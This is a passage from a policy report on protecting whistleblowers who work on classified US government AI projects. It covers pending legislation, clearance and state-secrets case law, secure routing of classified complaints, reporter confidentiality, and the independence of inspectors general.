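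Two bills concern agencies' own nondisclosure agreements. One, from Virginia Democrats, would let federal employees sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking such an agreement by blowing the whistle. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that they proposed it while the Trump administration was considering a large expansion of these agreements. The other is the Whistleblower Anti-Gag Act of 2026 from Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and the lead sponsor of S. 1792.

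Capitol Releases describes another Grassley bill, which covers "duty speech", meaning reports that employees make as part of their normal job. Some rulings require these employees to prove actual retaliation, while other whistleblowers have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The bill would apply the easier test to both. This could matter to a government employee who tests AI models, whose job is largely to report faults.

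### When the government withdraws the clearance

Suppose the programme manager tells the agency's security office that the engineer has mishandled logs, and the agency suspends the engineer's clearance. The company's contract requires cleared staff, and it has no work to offer that doesn't need a clearance, so it dismisses the engineer. The company can then tell the Labor Department that it would have dismissed anyone who lost a clearance, which may well be true.

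To answer that, the engineer would have to show that the suspension itself was a reprisal. *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, makes this very difficult. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then removed him from his job, which required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases.

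The Court ruled 5 to 3 that the board could not review the reasons for the denial. It reasoned that deciding whom to trust with secrets requires predicting future behaviour, and that this judgment belongs to the executive branch. The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether it had followed its procedures, whether the job required a clearance and whether a transfer to other work was feasible.

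Lower courts have applied *Egan* to many other kinds of employment claim, but they still allow two arguments that could help the engineer. The first is about the company's own conduct. In 2011 a federal appeals court agreed to hear a discrimination claim by Hossein Zeinali, an engineer whom Raytheon had dismissed after the government denied him a clearance. He argued that Raytheon had kept other engineers who lacked clearances. The court could examine that claim without reviewing the government's clearance decision, although Zeinali lost for lack of evidence. If the engineer's company had found uncleared work for colleagues in the same position, the same argument might succeed.

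The other opening is a 2012 ruling in which another appeals court said that an FBI employee could bring a discrimination claim over security allegations that colleagues had knowingly made up. The ruling would fit a case in which the manager invented the mishandled logs. But the FBI employee was suing the government under a different statute, and the Senate bill provides no claim against an agency. The ruling also would not cover a truthful report made out of spite, such as one about a minor lapse that the manager had overlooked for years.

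A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), prohibits agencies from withdrawing a clearance in reprisal for a lawful disclosure, and also appears to cover contractors' employees. Reprisal complaints are reviewed only within the executive branch, and the statute does not provide for an appeal to a court. An agency can also suspend a clearance for up to a year while it investigates, during which the employee may have no right to a review. In that time, the employee could be removed from a project and an AI model could go into wide use.

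The best recent evidence on how this law works comes from the FBI. The Government Accountability Office's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) examined how the Justice Department's inspector general handles reprisal complaints from FBI staff. Between 2018 and 2023, the inspector general closed only four complaints about clearances. One reason may be that staff did not know they could file such complaints, because the FBI's mandatory whistleblower training did not mention them.

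GAO found that one employee complained of reassignment, poor appraisals and a revoked clearance but used only the procedure for personnel actions, which does not cover clearances. Another employee complained about a revoked clearance to an office that had no power to decide the issue, so the office dismissed that part of the complaint. In a third case, the inspector general could not investigate because the FBI had suspended the employee's clearance for less than a year. The FBI later restored the clearance.

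GAO estimated that the offices that investigate reprisal also missed the 15-day deadline for acknowledging a complaint in 46% of the cases closed between 2018 and 2022. The inspector general accepted GAO's recommendations and said that the office was meeting the deadline in 2024. Four complaints at one agency are too few to show how often officials misuse clearances, and GAO did not reassess whether any of the complainants were right. But the FBI has trained its staff on whistleblower rights for years, and an AI company new to classified work is unlikely to explain this law better.

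### Secret evidence in court

The state secrets privilege can also be an obstacle for an engineer who still has a clearance. It lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, after an Air Force bomber crashed and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The head of the department concerned has to claim the privilege personally. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded however badly the worker needs it, and the judge may have to dismiss the case.

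The government can claim the privilege in a lawsuit between two private parties, such as one the engineer brought against the company. The engineer would need to prove a reasonable belief that the model was dangerous, and the logs are the obvious evidence. The company might need secret evidence too, for example to show that it removed the engineer for mishandling files.

Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator whom the FBI fired in 2002 after she reported misconduct and security failures in her unit, lost her case this way. The Attorney General claimed the privilege, and a court dismissed her lawsuit in 2004. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could read the classified files, later found support for many of her main allegations and concluded that they were at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision to fire her. That finding would have strongly supported her case under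 the test that the Senate bill borrows, but the inspector general could not award her anything, and the court never heard the evidence.

### Arguments about the bill

Supporters mostly argue that the government needs what AI workers know. Twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote in 2025 to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee has the bill. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the organisations said that employees had repeatedly warned of dangers before regulators did, often when the conduct was not yet illegal.

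An anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues suggests some reasons people don't report concerns. One AI worker knew of no government route for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another thought that contacting journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a structured channel. These individual comments do not show how common such views are.

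Bullock and Arnold stress that the bill requires little of companies. It does not delay products or require paperwork, and a company complies by not punishing whistleblowers. As evidence that whistleblowers are useful even to well-equipped regulators, Bullock and Arnold cite the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has paid 444 whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Luskin makes a similar point in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, citing Justice Department figures showing that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the money recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion.

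Both figures come from schemes that pay whistleblowers a share of the proceeds. The Senate bill offers no rewards, so it would probably attract fewer reports. An engineer could still seek a reward under the False Claims Act if the company had defrauded the government about the model, but not for reporting a danger that involved no fraud.

Bullock and Arnold found no substantial opposition from industry in mid-2025. The usual business objection to such laws is that they expose trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a worker can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the company trains its models. If the report must include a trade secret, federal law already allows the worker to disclose it in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. Wilson and colleagues also know of few cases in which a whistleblower has leaked a trade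 secret. This is a good answer for commercial information but not for classified information, because disclosing that to an official who lacks access is unlawful even in confidence.

Wilson and colleagues accept that a whistleblower law can contain exceptions for national security. Under the bill's current wording, a frightened employee could read "any Member of Congress" literally and commit a crime. The obvious fix is to let staff take classified information directly to Congress, but when a 1998 Senate bill proposed this, the Justice Department argued that it was unconstitutional because it would deprive the President of control over national security information. Congress disagreed but settled for the urgent-concern procedure, which sends complaints through the agency head.

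Some critics want the bill to go further. Luskin would add breaches of a company's own safety rules to the list of reportable matters. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far but find three gaps. One is that it excludes unpaid testers, which would also leave out an academic whom an agency had cleared to test a model without pay.

Their second criticism is that the bill helps only after someone has spoken. It makes a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but doesn't forbid companies from writing one. The critics cite a March 2026 GAO report, which found that employees who don't know the agreement is unenforceable will stay silent. An SEC rule prohibits imposing such agreements at all, and one company paid an $18 million penalty under that rule. The problem is worse for cleared staff because their agreement with the government is enforceable,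 and few people can tell where it ends and the company's begins.

The bill's remaining gap is that it may not protect employees' equity. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that are hard to sell without the company's cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would count the loss of shares as a reprisal under the bill, and they propose adding one sentence to settle the question. They do not discuss security clearances, which give the government similar leverage over engineers on classified projects.

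### Progress to December 2026

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, according to U.S. Senate records. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by offering nearly identical protections as an amendment, S.Amdt. 6115, to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised the amendment for covering contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors.

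In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Because one objection is enough, the failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would go. The timing was also poor, as wider talks between the parties on AI safety had stalled that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

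A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower clauses, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a weaker step in the same direction. The draft was later split into 11 bills, and its safety rules were introduced separately as the FRONTIER Act. Saxena lists that act's duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside reviews. His list does not include whistleblower protection, so the draft's clauses may have been dropped in the split. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a floor vote in December.

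That left the defence bill. The whistleblower protections in the House version's incident-reporting programme may be closer to what cleared staff need than the Grassley and Coons text, because they would operate inside the Pentagon, which holds the secrets. On 1 December Congress was still negotiating over what to add to the final bill. Lau and colleagues described additions on AI chip exports, and it was unclear whether either set of whistleblower protections would be included. If both are left out, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. The whistleblower bill has supporters in both parties, so the change to Democratic majorities need not hurt it.

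### Clauses for classified reports

A new version could keep the present text for unclassified concerns and add a short part for classified ones. It would need five clauses:

1. Authorised recipients. The bill should name the inspectors general who can take classified complaints, the intelligence committees, and any cleared specialists whom an inspector general appoints. It could provide that "a disclosure of classified information to a recipient named in this section, by a method approved for that information, is a lawful act". A second sentence should state that the bill does not authorise classified disclosures to anyone else. This would warn employees off the literal reading of "any Member of Congress" and answer part of the security objection.

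2. Government reprisals. The definition of "employer" should include federal agencies, with an express waiver of immunity so that Peck's case does not repeat itself. The bill should also forbid a federal official to order or request a reprisal by a contractor, as S. 874 would.

3. Notice to staff. Wilson and colleagues want companies to tell employees about their whistleblower rights, which S. 1792 does not require. For cleared staff, the notice should list the lawful recipients and explain the separate procedure for clearances. The FBI cases show how easily people choose the wrong one.

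4. Secret evidence. Since 1980, judges in criminal trials have been able to replace classified evidence with an unclassified summary. The bill could allow the same in reprisal cases. It could also let an inspector general with access to the files decide whether the report contributed to the punishment, and make that finding binding on the Labor Department and the court. Edmonds might then have won her case without a judge seeing a single secret document.

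5. Clearance decisions. The bill should treat the suspension or loss of a clearance, and removal from a compartment's access list, as possible reprisals. The *Egan* decision left some room for this, since the Court said that judges stay out of such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The executive branch would probably fight any clause that let a court restore a clearance. A more modest version would leave the clearance to the agency but require the employer to keep paying the engineer, and to offer uncleared work where it exists, until someone outside the programme had reviewed the withdrawal. The agency should bear the cost if the reviewer found a reprisal, because otherwise the company would pay for a decision that it did not make.

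## Moving a classified report without exposing the secret or the reporter

An engineer who knows which office may lawfully receive a report still has to send it securely. Sending classified details through the wrong system is a security breach, and possibly a crime, even if the warning is correct. Even a report sent securely can reveal its author, because only a few people could have written it.

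### The security case for tight handling

A report about a hidden fault in a classified model would help a foreign intelligence service, because it would describe what the model does, where it runs and how its behaviour escapes the tests. Careless official handling can also spread a secret. Fox (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told the House intelligence committee about a classified memo that ODNI staff drafted after a member of the public made allegations against another agency's employee. The unsigned draft reached at least three other government bodies, and the press then published its contents. The other agency's security office investigated only the ODNI staff who had first handled the allegations. Fox was asking Congress for stronger powers, and outsiders cannot easily check his account because he did not name the agency.

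Within about a week of lawmakers reading the complaint about Gabbard, newspapers reported that it stemmed from an intercepted call between two foreign nationals, according to AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). AP could not confirm the reports. The source of the leak is not publicly known.

Few complaints are this sensitive. Fox's office received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years. In a letter quoted in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), he wrote that only one earlier case in the office's history, in 2020, had to be delivered to Congress by hand. An AI channel could therefore use existing secure networks for most reports and a special route for the rest.

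### From first call to storage

The Pentagon inspector general's hotline publishes rules for classified complaints. They are a good model for the early steps but leave out some of the later ones.

1. First contact. The reporter phones on an ordinary line, asks how to file and gives no classified details. The DoD Office of Inspector General offers advice this way and can arrange a secure call. U.S. Space Command's *Classified Information* likewise tells staff to phone for instructions. The caller can say that the matter is Top Secret and needs a reader with special access, but should not name the project.

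2. A secure system or room. Secret complaints go through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret material, and Top Secret ones through JWICS, its Top Secret counterpart. The hotline has a web form and an email address on each. A company engineer without an account would need a meeting in an approved room. Top Secret papers cannot go by post, but a courier can carry them. The hotline suggests arranging this with the reporter's own security office or by phoning the hotline. Phoning is safer, because a local security officer who books a courier to an inspector general will realise that somebody is complaining.

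3. Marking. Each paragraph needs a label showing its classification. DoD Office of Inspector General's *About the ICWPA* points staff to the Pentagon's marking guide, but it also still gives the pre-2022 definition of an urgent concern, which is another reason to phone first. Someone unsure about a paragraph should use the higher label and ask the recipient's staff to check it. Asking the programme manager would reveal the complaint.

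4. Compartment check. The recipient confirms that a named reader is on the compartment's access list before the reporter sends anything from that compartment. The hotline's published rules do not explain how to do this. An account on JWICS does not put its holder on any particular list.

5. Evidence. The reporter sends a little at first. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Read Before Filing* advises complainants to attach only the most relevant information and to keep files under 5 MB, which would rule out most collections of model logs. The report can list the files and times instead, and investigators can collect the originals. If the reporter can also supply each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, investigators can tell whether anyone has since altered the file.

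6. Receipt. The recipient gives the reporter an unclassified slip with the date, a reference number and a count of the items received. The hotline's rules do not mention a receipt, but without one the reporter may struggle to prove when the report arrived.

7. Storage. The annex goes into a safe or server approved for that compartment, and the reporter's name goes into a separate file. A notice on a 2021 hotline file from the DoD Office of Inspector General limits access to people who need it to respond to the inspector general, and forbids showing the file to subjects or witnesses. Sensitive cases need more than this. A spokesperson for the IC IG's office said that the Gabbard complaint required special handling and storage, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Hides Whistleblower Report Against Her in Safe* (2026).

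According to lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, their client in that case started with a single page that left out compartmented information, because the client did not know who in the inspector general's office would read it. The lawyers say investigators then asked for the evidence and explained where and how to submit it. ODNI's general counsel, however, claimed that the complainant had put highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The form is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A first form limited to a contact method and a classification level would make such a dispute less likely.

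A secure network can still expose a report to the people who run it. McClanahan (2020), in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Committee on Oversight and Reform*, described how the CIA read emails about confidential disclosures between the IC IG's head of whistleblowing and a senator's office, and gave them to its own inspector general. The CIA had access because the IC IG's office used CIA email servers. McClanahan, whose law firm represents intelligence whistleblowers, contrasted this with the Homeland Security inspector general, who had separate computer staff and barriers to keep the department out. A recipient of AI complaints needs at least that much separation.

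### Standing access or approval case by case

Inspectors general have a legal right to see compartmented records, but someone still has to add individual investigators to each compartment's access list. If no one at the IC IG's office is on the list for the engineer's compartment, the office has to ask the programme's security officer to admit an investigator. That officer probably works for the programme manager, who then knows when an inspector general took an interest in the compartment. If one engineer was asking awkward questions about the logs the week before, the manager can guess who made the report.

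The Gabbard complaint shows how much a request for permission can reveal. On 6 June 2025, the complainant requested security guidance on contacting the intelligence committees, and the inspector general's counsel asked Gabbard's acting general counsel for it the same day. From then on, Gabbard's legal office knew that the complaint existed and that its author wanted to speak to Congress.

The inspector general's office repeated the request at least monthly. Gabbard first heard of it at a meeting with Fox on 4 December, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) reports that she gave final approval on 30 January 2026 for Fox to share the complaint. On 24 February the complainant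 still had no guidance on meeting the committees, according to the office of Sen. Mark Warner.

Some of the delay may have been unintentional. Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that ODNI's general counsel told Fox "complexity in the classification" had contributed. Fox also cited a government shutdown and his own arrival in October. But a route agreed in advance would have been less vulnerable to all of these problems.

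With a standing list, a few of the recipient's staff get access to each compartment when it opens, so they don't have to request it when someone later files a complaint. This makes those staff more attractive targets for spies, but agencies can limit the damage by giving each of them only a few compartments and recording every file they open.

Agencies can also revoke an inspector general's standing access, as the Department of Homeland Security did. One of the databases closed to its inspector general managed counterintelligence information, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*. McClanahan identified a related conflict of interest, in which an agency's security office decides what the inspector general's staff may see, even though those staff might have to investigate that office. He suggested that inspectors general employ their own security staff to make these decisions.

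Where standing access is impossible, routine requests for access can partly conceal a complaint. Suppose an office asks to enter 20 compartments a year for ordinary inspections and one more because of a complaint. The chance that any given request stems from a complaint is then 1 in 21, or about 5%. A manager who is hiding a bad result will think a complaint is more likely than that. For a classified AI project, it would be better to give two investigators and a technical specialist standing access before work begins.

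### A short notice with a classified annex

A report can be split into an unclassified notice, which can be shared freely, and a classified annex. The notice might read: "On 3 June a cleared employee reported a concern about the reliability of an AI system. The inspector general holds a classified annex, reference 0417." The annex would describe the model, the logs and the manager's omission.

The notice gives the committees something to ask about, and the engineer can show it to a lawyer who has no clearance, but it would not persuade anyone that the danger is real. Facts that are harmless separately, such as the names of an AI company and an agency, can also reveal a secret when they appear together. The recipient's own classification reviewers should approve the wording, with a deadline of a few days to avoid another delay.

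The classified annex should make sense by itself. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community used to issue an unclassified semiannual report with an annex containing only the classified parts. In 2025 it began writing two complete versions, one classified and one unclassified, so that a cleared reader needs only the classified one.

An approved notice would also have helped the lawyers in the Gabbard case. While waiting for guidance, they used Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026) to offer the committees an unclassified briefing. ODNI's general counsel warned that they or their client could face criminal charges if they revealed secrets in a briefing. That could happen by accident if a lawmaker's question drew out a classified detail, whereas reviewers can check a written notice beforehand.

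Lawmakers eventually read the complaint on a "read-and-return" basis, so they could not keep a copy. It was heavily redacted, according to Warner's office, and ODNI refused to provide the unredacted intelligence report behind it, citing executive privilege. Handling like this protects a secret well but gives lawmakers little they can check. In an AI case, a lawmaker who read about the oversteps without seeing any test results would have to take either the engineer's word or the manager's.

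### Named, confidential or anonymous

A named reporter is easiest to question and believe, but also easiest to punish. A confidential reporter gives their name to the recipient, who keeps it from everyone else. An anonymous reporter gives no name.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concluded that an AI whistleblower programme would work better if people could report anonymously and get advice before deciding whether to report. Both recommendations make sense for classified work, but anonymity is much harder to provide because people log in to classified networks with individual accounts, which agencies monitor for signs of spying. A form on JWICS that does not ask for a name may still leave a record of who filled it in.

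The facts in a report can identify its author too. Suppose 12 people have access to the engineer's compartment. Seven of them can open the raw logs, three opened the relevant files last month, and only one also opened the model's activity reports. A report that compares the logs with the activity reports points to that person even if it is unsigned.

Anonymity also makes the urgent-concern procedure harder to use, because the inspector general has to check that the complainant is eligible and intends to report to Congress. Investigators are more likely to find a technical complaint not credible if they cannot ask follow-up questions.

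Confidential reporting is therefore usually the best choice for a small team. By law, the IC IG may not reveal an employee's identity without consent, except to Justice Department officials deciding on a prosecution or where disclosure is "unavoidable" during an investigation. In a team of 12, disclosure may often be unavoidable, so investigators should warn the engineer before taking any step that would reveal who complained.

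A report can also leak from the recipient's office. On 9 May 2025, after the Gabbard complainant had first made contact but before the filing was complete, Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office. Greenblatt's *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* criticised the appointment as a threat to the office's independence. Gabbard's press secretary said that Kirk was there as part of the transition team and had found evidence that the office was politicised. Whistleblower Aid's letter does not claim that Kirk saw the complaint, but anyone who files one needs to know who can open it. Fox gave another reason to restrict access to identity files. In 2021 an intelligence contractor searched 159 people's security profiles without authorisation, and removing the contractor took more than two years.

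Several safeguards would make identification harder:

- Automatic log copies. The project sends all its model logs to the recipient every day, so investigators can read the relevant ones without asking the manager. This creates another large store of secrets to protect.
- Shared log reviews. If every engineer has to check a sample of logs each week, opening a particular file no longer singles anyone out.
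- Records of searches for the reporter. The system tells the recipient whenever a manager looks up who opened a file. A search the day after an inspector's visit would be useful evidence of an attempt to find the complainant.
- Rewording. Investigators describe the concern in their own words before asking the agency about it, since colleagues may recognise the engineer's phrases.

### A surrogate for the reporter

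Hastings-Woodhouse proposed letting a surrogate speak for the reporter during a technical dispute. The engineer would explain the finding to the surrogate, who would present it to the review panel and bring back its questions. She noted that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies prohibit it.

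A surrogate would be most useful when the panel has many questions, since an anonymous written report gives the panel no one to ask. The surrogate would need access to the compartment and enough technical knowledge to defend the finding without consulting the engineer often. If few people meet both conditions, the manager may identify the reporter by watching whom the surrogate meets. The surrogate may also face retaliation. It would therefore be better to appoint someone from outside the project before any complaint arises, and to have them meet regularly with everyone on the team.

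If the panel came from the project's internal audit team, its members would already have access, but they might also recognise the engineer's work.

### Access to a lawyer

A lawyer can tell the engineer which office may receive a report and whether the conduct is illegal. McClanahan said that some clients have seen something improper but lawful, so good advice also saves investigators time. But the engineer cannot describe a classified programme to an ordinary lawyer.

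Some agencies solve this by granting the lawyer limited security access. The client hires the lawyer without revealing any secrets, and one of them asks the agency's general counsel or security office to approve access. The agency runs a shorter background check than for a full clearance, and the lawyer signs a nondisclosure agreement. The client can then share classified information directly relevant to the case. The procedure works well where agencies use it, according to McClanahan, but the agency learns from the request that one of its staff has hired a whistleblower lawyer.

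Other agencies refuse, as the CIA did with McClanahan's client John Reidy, a contractor who tried to report what he called a "massive intelligence failure". The CIA would not let him give the classified details to any of his lawyers, even those with full clearances. It told the intelligence committees that it had fully investigated his claims and found no merit in them. McClanahan learned much later that the CIA had decided it did not have to investigate, because its lawyers thought a contractor had no whistleblower rights. When the IC IG later ordered an investigation, the CIA investigator refused to arrange the interview through McClanahan.

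Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Reidy had warned about a compromised communications system whose failure led to the deaths of more than two dozen CIA sources in China. McClanahan, Reidy's lawyer, could not confirm this because the CIA never let him learn the details. His testimony is an advocate's account of his own client, but it shows how a lawyer without access to classified details can miss a false answer.

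If the agency refuses access, cleared staff must put any message meant for their lawyer through prepublication review, the process agencies use to remove secrets from books and articles. Under a 2011 CIA regulation that McClanahan cited, current employees had to name their supervisor, and the review office notified a manager, who had to agree. The manager could therefore learn about the complaint before the lawyer did.

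McClanahan proposed that Congress require agencies to consider giving a whistleblower's lawyer limited access. He also wanted whistleblowers to have the right to a lawyer in interviews. His proposal would have Congress forbid review offices from revealing that a complaint exists, but reviewers could still ask other offices isolated questions, such as whether the name of a piece of software is classified.

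Congress does not appear to have adopted any of these proposals. As of April 2026, the IC IG's statute still gives complainants no right to a cleared lawyer. It now requires the inspector general to give employees "reasonable support" to put a complaint in writing, which helps someone without a lawyer but does not replace independent advice. Individual agencies may have changed their own rules since 2020.

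Lawyers' access has also become less secure. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Mark Zaid, who later represented the Gabbard complainant. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December while Zaid's lawsuit continued. An inspector general could reduce the risk by keeping a list of lawyers who already hold limited access and handling the requests itself. The agency would then not know which employee had hired a lawyer.

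### The engineer's report, step by step

The table follows the engineer from the invented case through the procedure, assuming the report goes to the IC IG.

| Step | What the engineer does | How a secret could leak | How the engineer's identity could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Calls the hotline from a personal phone and asks for a secure meeting | Naming the model or agency on an open line | Using a company phone or email account |
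| Secure room | Meets an investigator away from the project's offices | A room not approved for the compartment | Badge and visitor records |
| Marking | Writes a short notice and a classified annex | A classified detail in the notice | Phrases the engineer has used at work |
| Compartment check | Waits until the office confirms a reader with access | An investigator without access reads the annex | The access request alerts the programme manager |
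| Evidence | Lists the log files and times | Investigators copy logs to an unsuitable system | A request for exactly those files |
| Receipt | Takes a slip with only a date, number and item count | The slip names the programme | Somebody finds it on the engineer's desk |
| Storage | Asks who can open the identity file | One intrusion exposes several compartments | Staff or network administrators open the file |

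Badge records are hard to avoid because secure rooms are usually in government buildings. In late 2025 or early 2026, the IC IG's office moved from one commercial site to five smaller offices inside ODNI facilities, partly to be more accessible to whistleblowers. ODNI staff can now visit more easily, but their colleagues may be more likely to see them go in. A company engineer who doesn't normally visit these buildings would need another reason to go there or would need to meet elsewhere.

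The evidence request needs the most care. The investigators could ask for three months of logs from the engineer's programme and two others, as part of a general review of AI systems. They could also interview everyone on the access list with the same questions, so that the engineer's interview would not stand out. The engineer should not reopen the files in the meantime.

None of this will hide an engineer who has already raised the problem with the programme manager. That engineer may be wiser to report confidentially and keep the dated receipt, which would help prove that the report came before any punishment.

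## Whether a report can reach someone independent of the project's leaders

Even if the engineer's report arrives securely, project leaders may have power over the person who receives it. Officials can dismiss the recipient, withhold the evidence or leave a request for instructions unanswered. US officials have done all three to inspectors general since 2025.

### Four tests

1. Dismissal. Who appoints the recipient, and who can remove them? A recipient who could lose the job over an unwelcome report has a reason to go slowly.
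2. Access. Who decides whether the recipient sees the secret material? If it is the programme manager, the recipient may only ever read the manager's version.
3. Delivery. Who can delay or block the report on its way to the final reader? This includes anyone whose permission the recipient needs.
4. Power. Can the final reader change the project, by ordering a fix, a pause or a corrected briefing?

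The table applies the tests to six possible recipients. The entries for a board assume that Congress creates it by law.

| Recipient | Dismissal | Access | Delivery | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) | President appoints with Senate consent and can dismiss after notice to Congress | Legal right to records, but agencies hold them | Director of National Intelligence | Can recommend and tell Congress |
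| AI safety institute (CAISI) | Commerce Department and White House | Agency that runs the project | Commerce Department and White House | None |
| Recipients in the Senate bill | Varies: regulators answer to the President, supervisors to the company, lawmakers to voters | The bill gives nobody access | Nobody has a duty to pass a report on | Some supervisors and regulators |
| Intelligence committees | Voters elect the members and party leaders assign them | Executive branch controls the files, though committees can subpoena | Agency head, before the report arrives | Only through budgets, laws and pressure |
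| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Only Congress can remove its head | Weak for intelligence records | Agencies, through classification reviews | Can recommend and tell Congress |
| Board with binding authority | President appoints and can probably dismiss at will | Whatever the law grants | Project leadership, if it writes the briefings | Can forbid the steps that the law lists |

Every recipient fails at least one test, but how much a failure matters depends on how senior the people responsible for the problem are. In the invented case, a programme manager hid a finding from senior officials. An inspector general is independent enough to handle that complaint, since the manager cannot dismiss the inspector general or stop the complaint from going to the agency head. If the agency head had told the manager to hide the finding, the complaint would go through the person it accused.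 If the instruction had come from the White House, the engineer would need a recipient outside the executive branch.

### The January 2025 dismissals

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. One of them was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office takes urgent concerns from NSA staff.

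A President may dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a specific explanation. Trump gave neither, and Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the law, CBS News reported. She still refused to reinstate them, because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

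Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on the President's power to remove officials, according to Government Executive (2025). The White House had defended the dismissals by calling the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". The Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in July 2026.

The 30-day notice period matters to anyone with a complaint in progress. A credible urgent concern should reach Congress in about three weeks, so one that an employee has just confirmed could get there before the period ends. A dismissal without notice removes that time. An acting successor inherits the complaint, but has just seen how easily the predecessor lost the job.

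Even proper notice to Congress may not keep an inspector general at work. Trump gave notice when he dismissed Michael Atkinson, who had handled the 2019 complaint, but put him on leave the same day. Congress restricted such leave in 2022.

The 2025 dismissals are good evidence that a President can remove many inspectors general at once and that a court may offer little help afterwards. The reason given for the dismissals does not connect them to any particular complaint, and they do not show that anyone has used this power to suppress a report about AI.

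### What *Trump v. Slaughter* allows

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) probably prevents Congress from protecting an AI inspector general with a law that lets the President dismiss them only for misconduct.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, the President could remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

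The Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considered executive. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld limits on the President's power to remove FTC commissioners.

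The Court's decision changes little for existing inspectors general, whom a President could already dismiss without proving misconduct. The Court did not decide whether Congress can require the President to give notice and reasons for a dismissal. But a new AI inspector general with stronger protection against dismissal would face an immediate legal challenge.

A lawyer defending such an office could argue that it exercises no executive power. The Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. This argument would work best for an office that only investigated and reported. However, inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and a statute places the IC IG under the Director's general supervision. The powers of arrest that Christopher Fox requested would make his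 office look more executive and harder to protect.

Less senior staff may be easier to protect. The ruling left open whether Congress can limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a presidential appointee. On 26 October a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that Trump's Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed one such officer, the prosecutor Maurene Comey. Furman wrote that the administration was trying to "upend" settled law that lets Congress regulate such removals, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*.

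If Furman's reasoning survives appeal, Congress could give some job security to the head of an AI unit inside an inspector general's office, even though the President could still dismiss the inspector general. Lucas (2026) reported in *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI* that the Justice Department plans to appeal. Comey had taken another job by the time of the ruling, so Furman reinstated her only retroactively, with about five months' back pay. A similar ruling for an AI investigator might come long after the investigation had ended.

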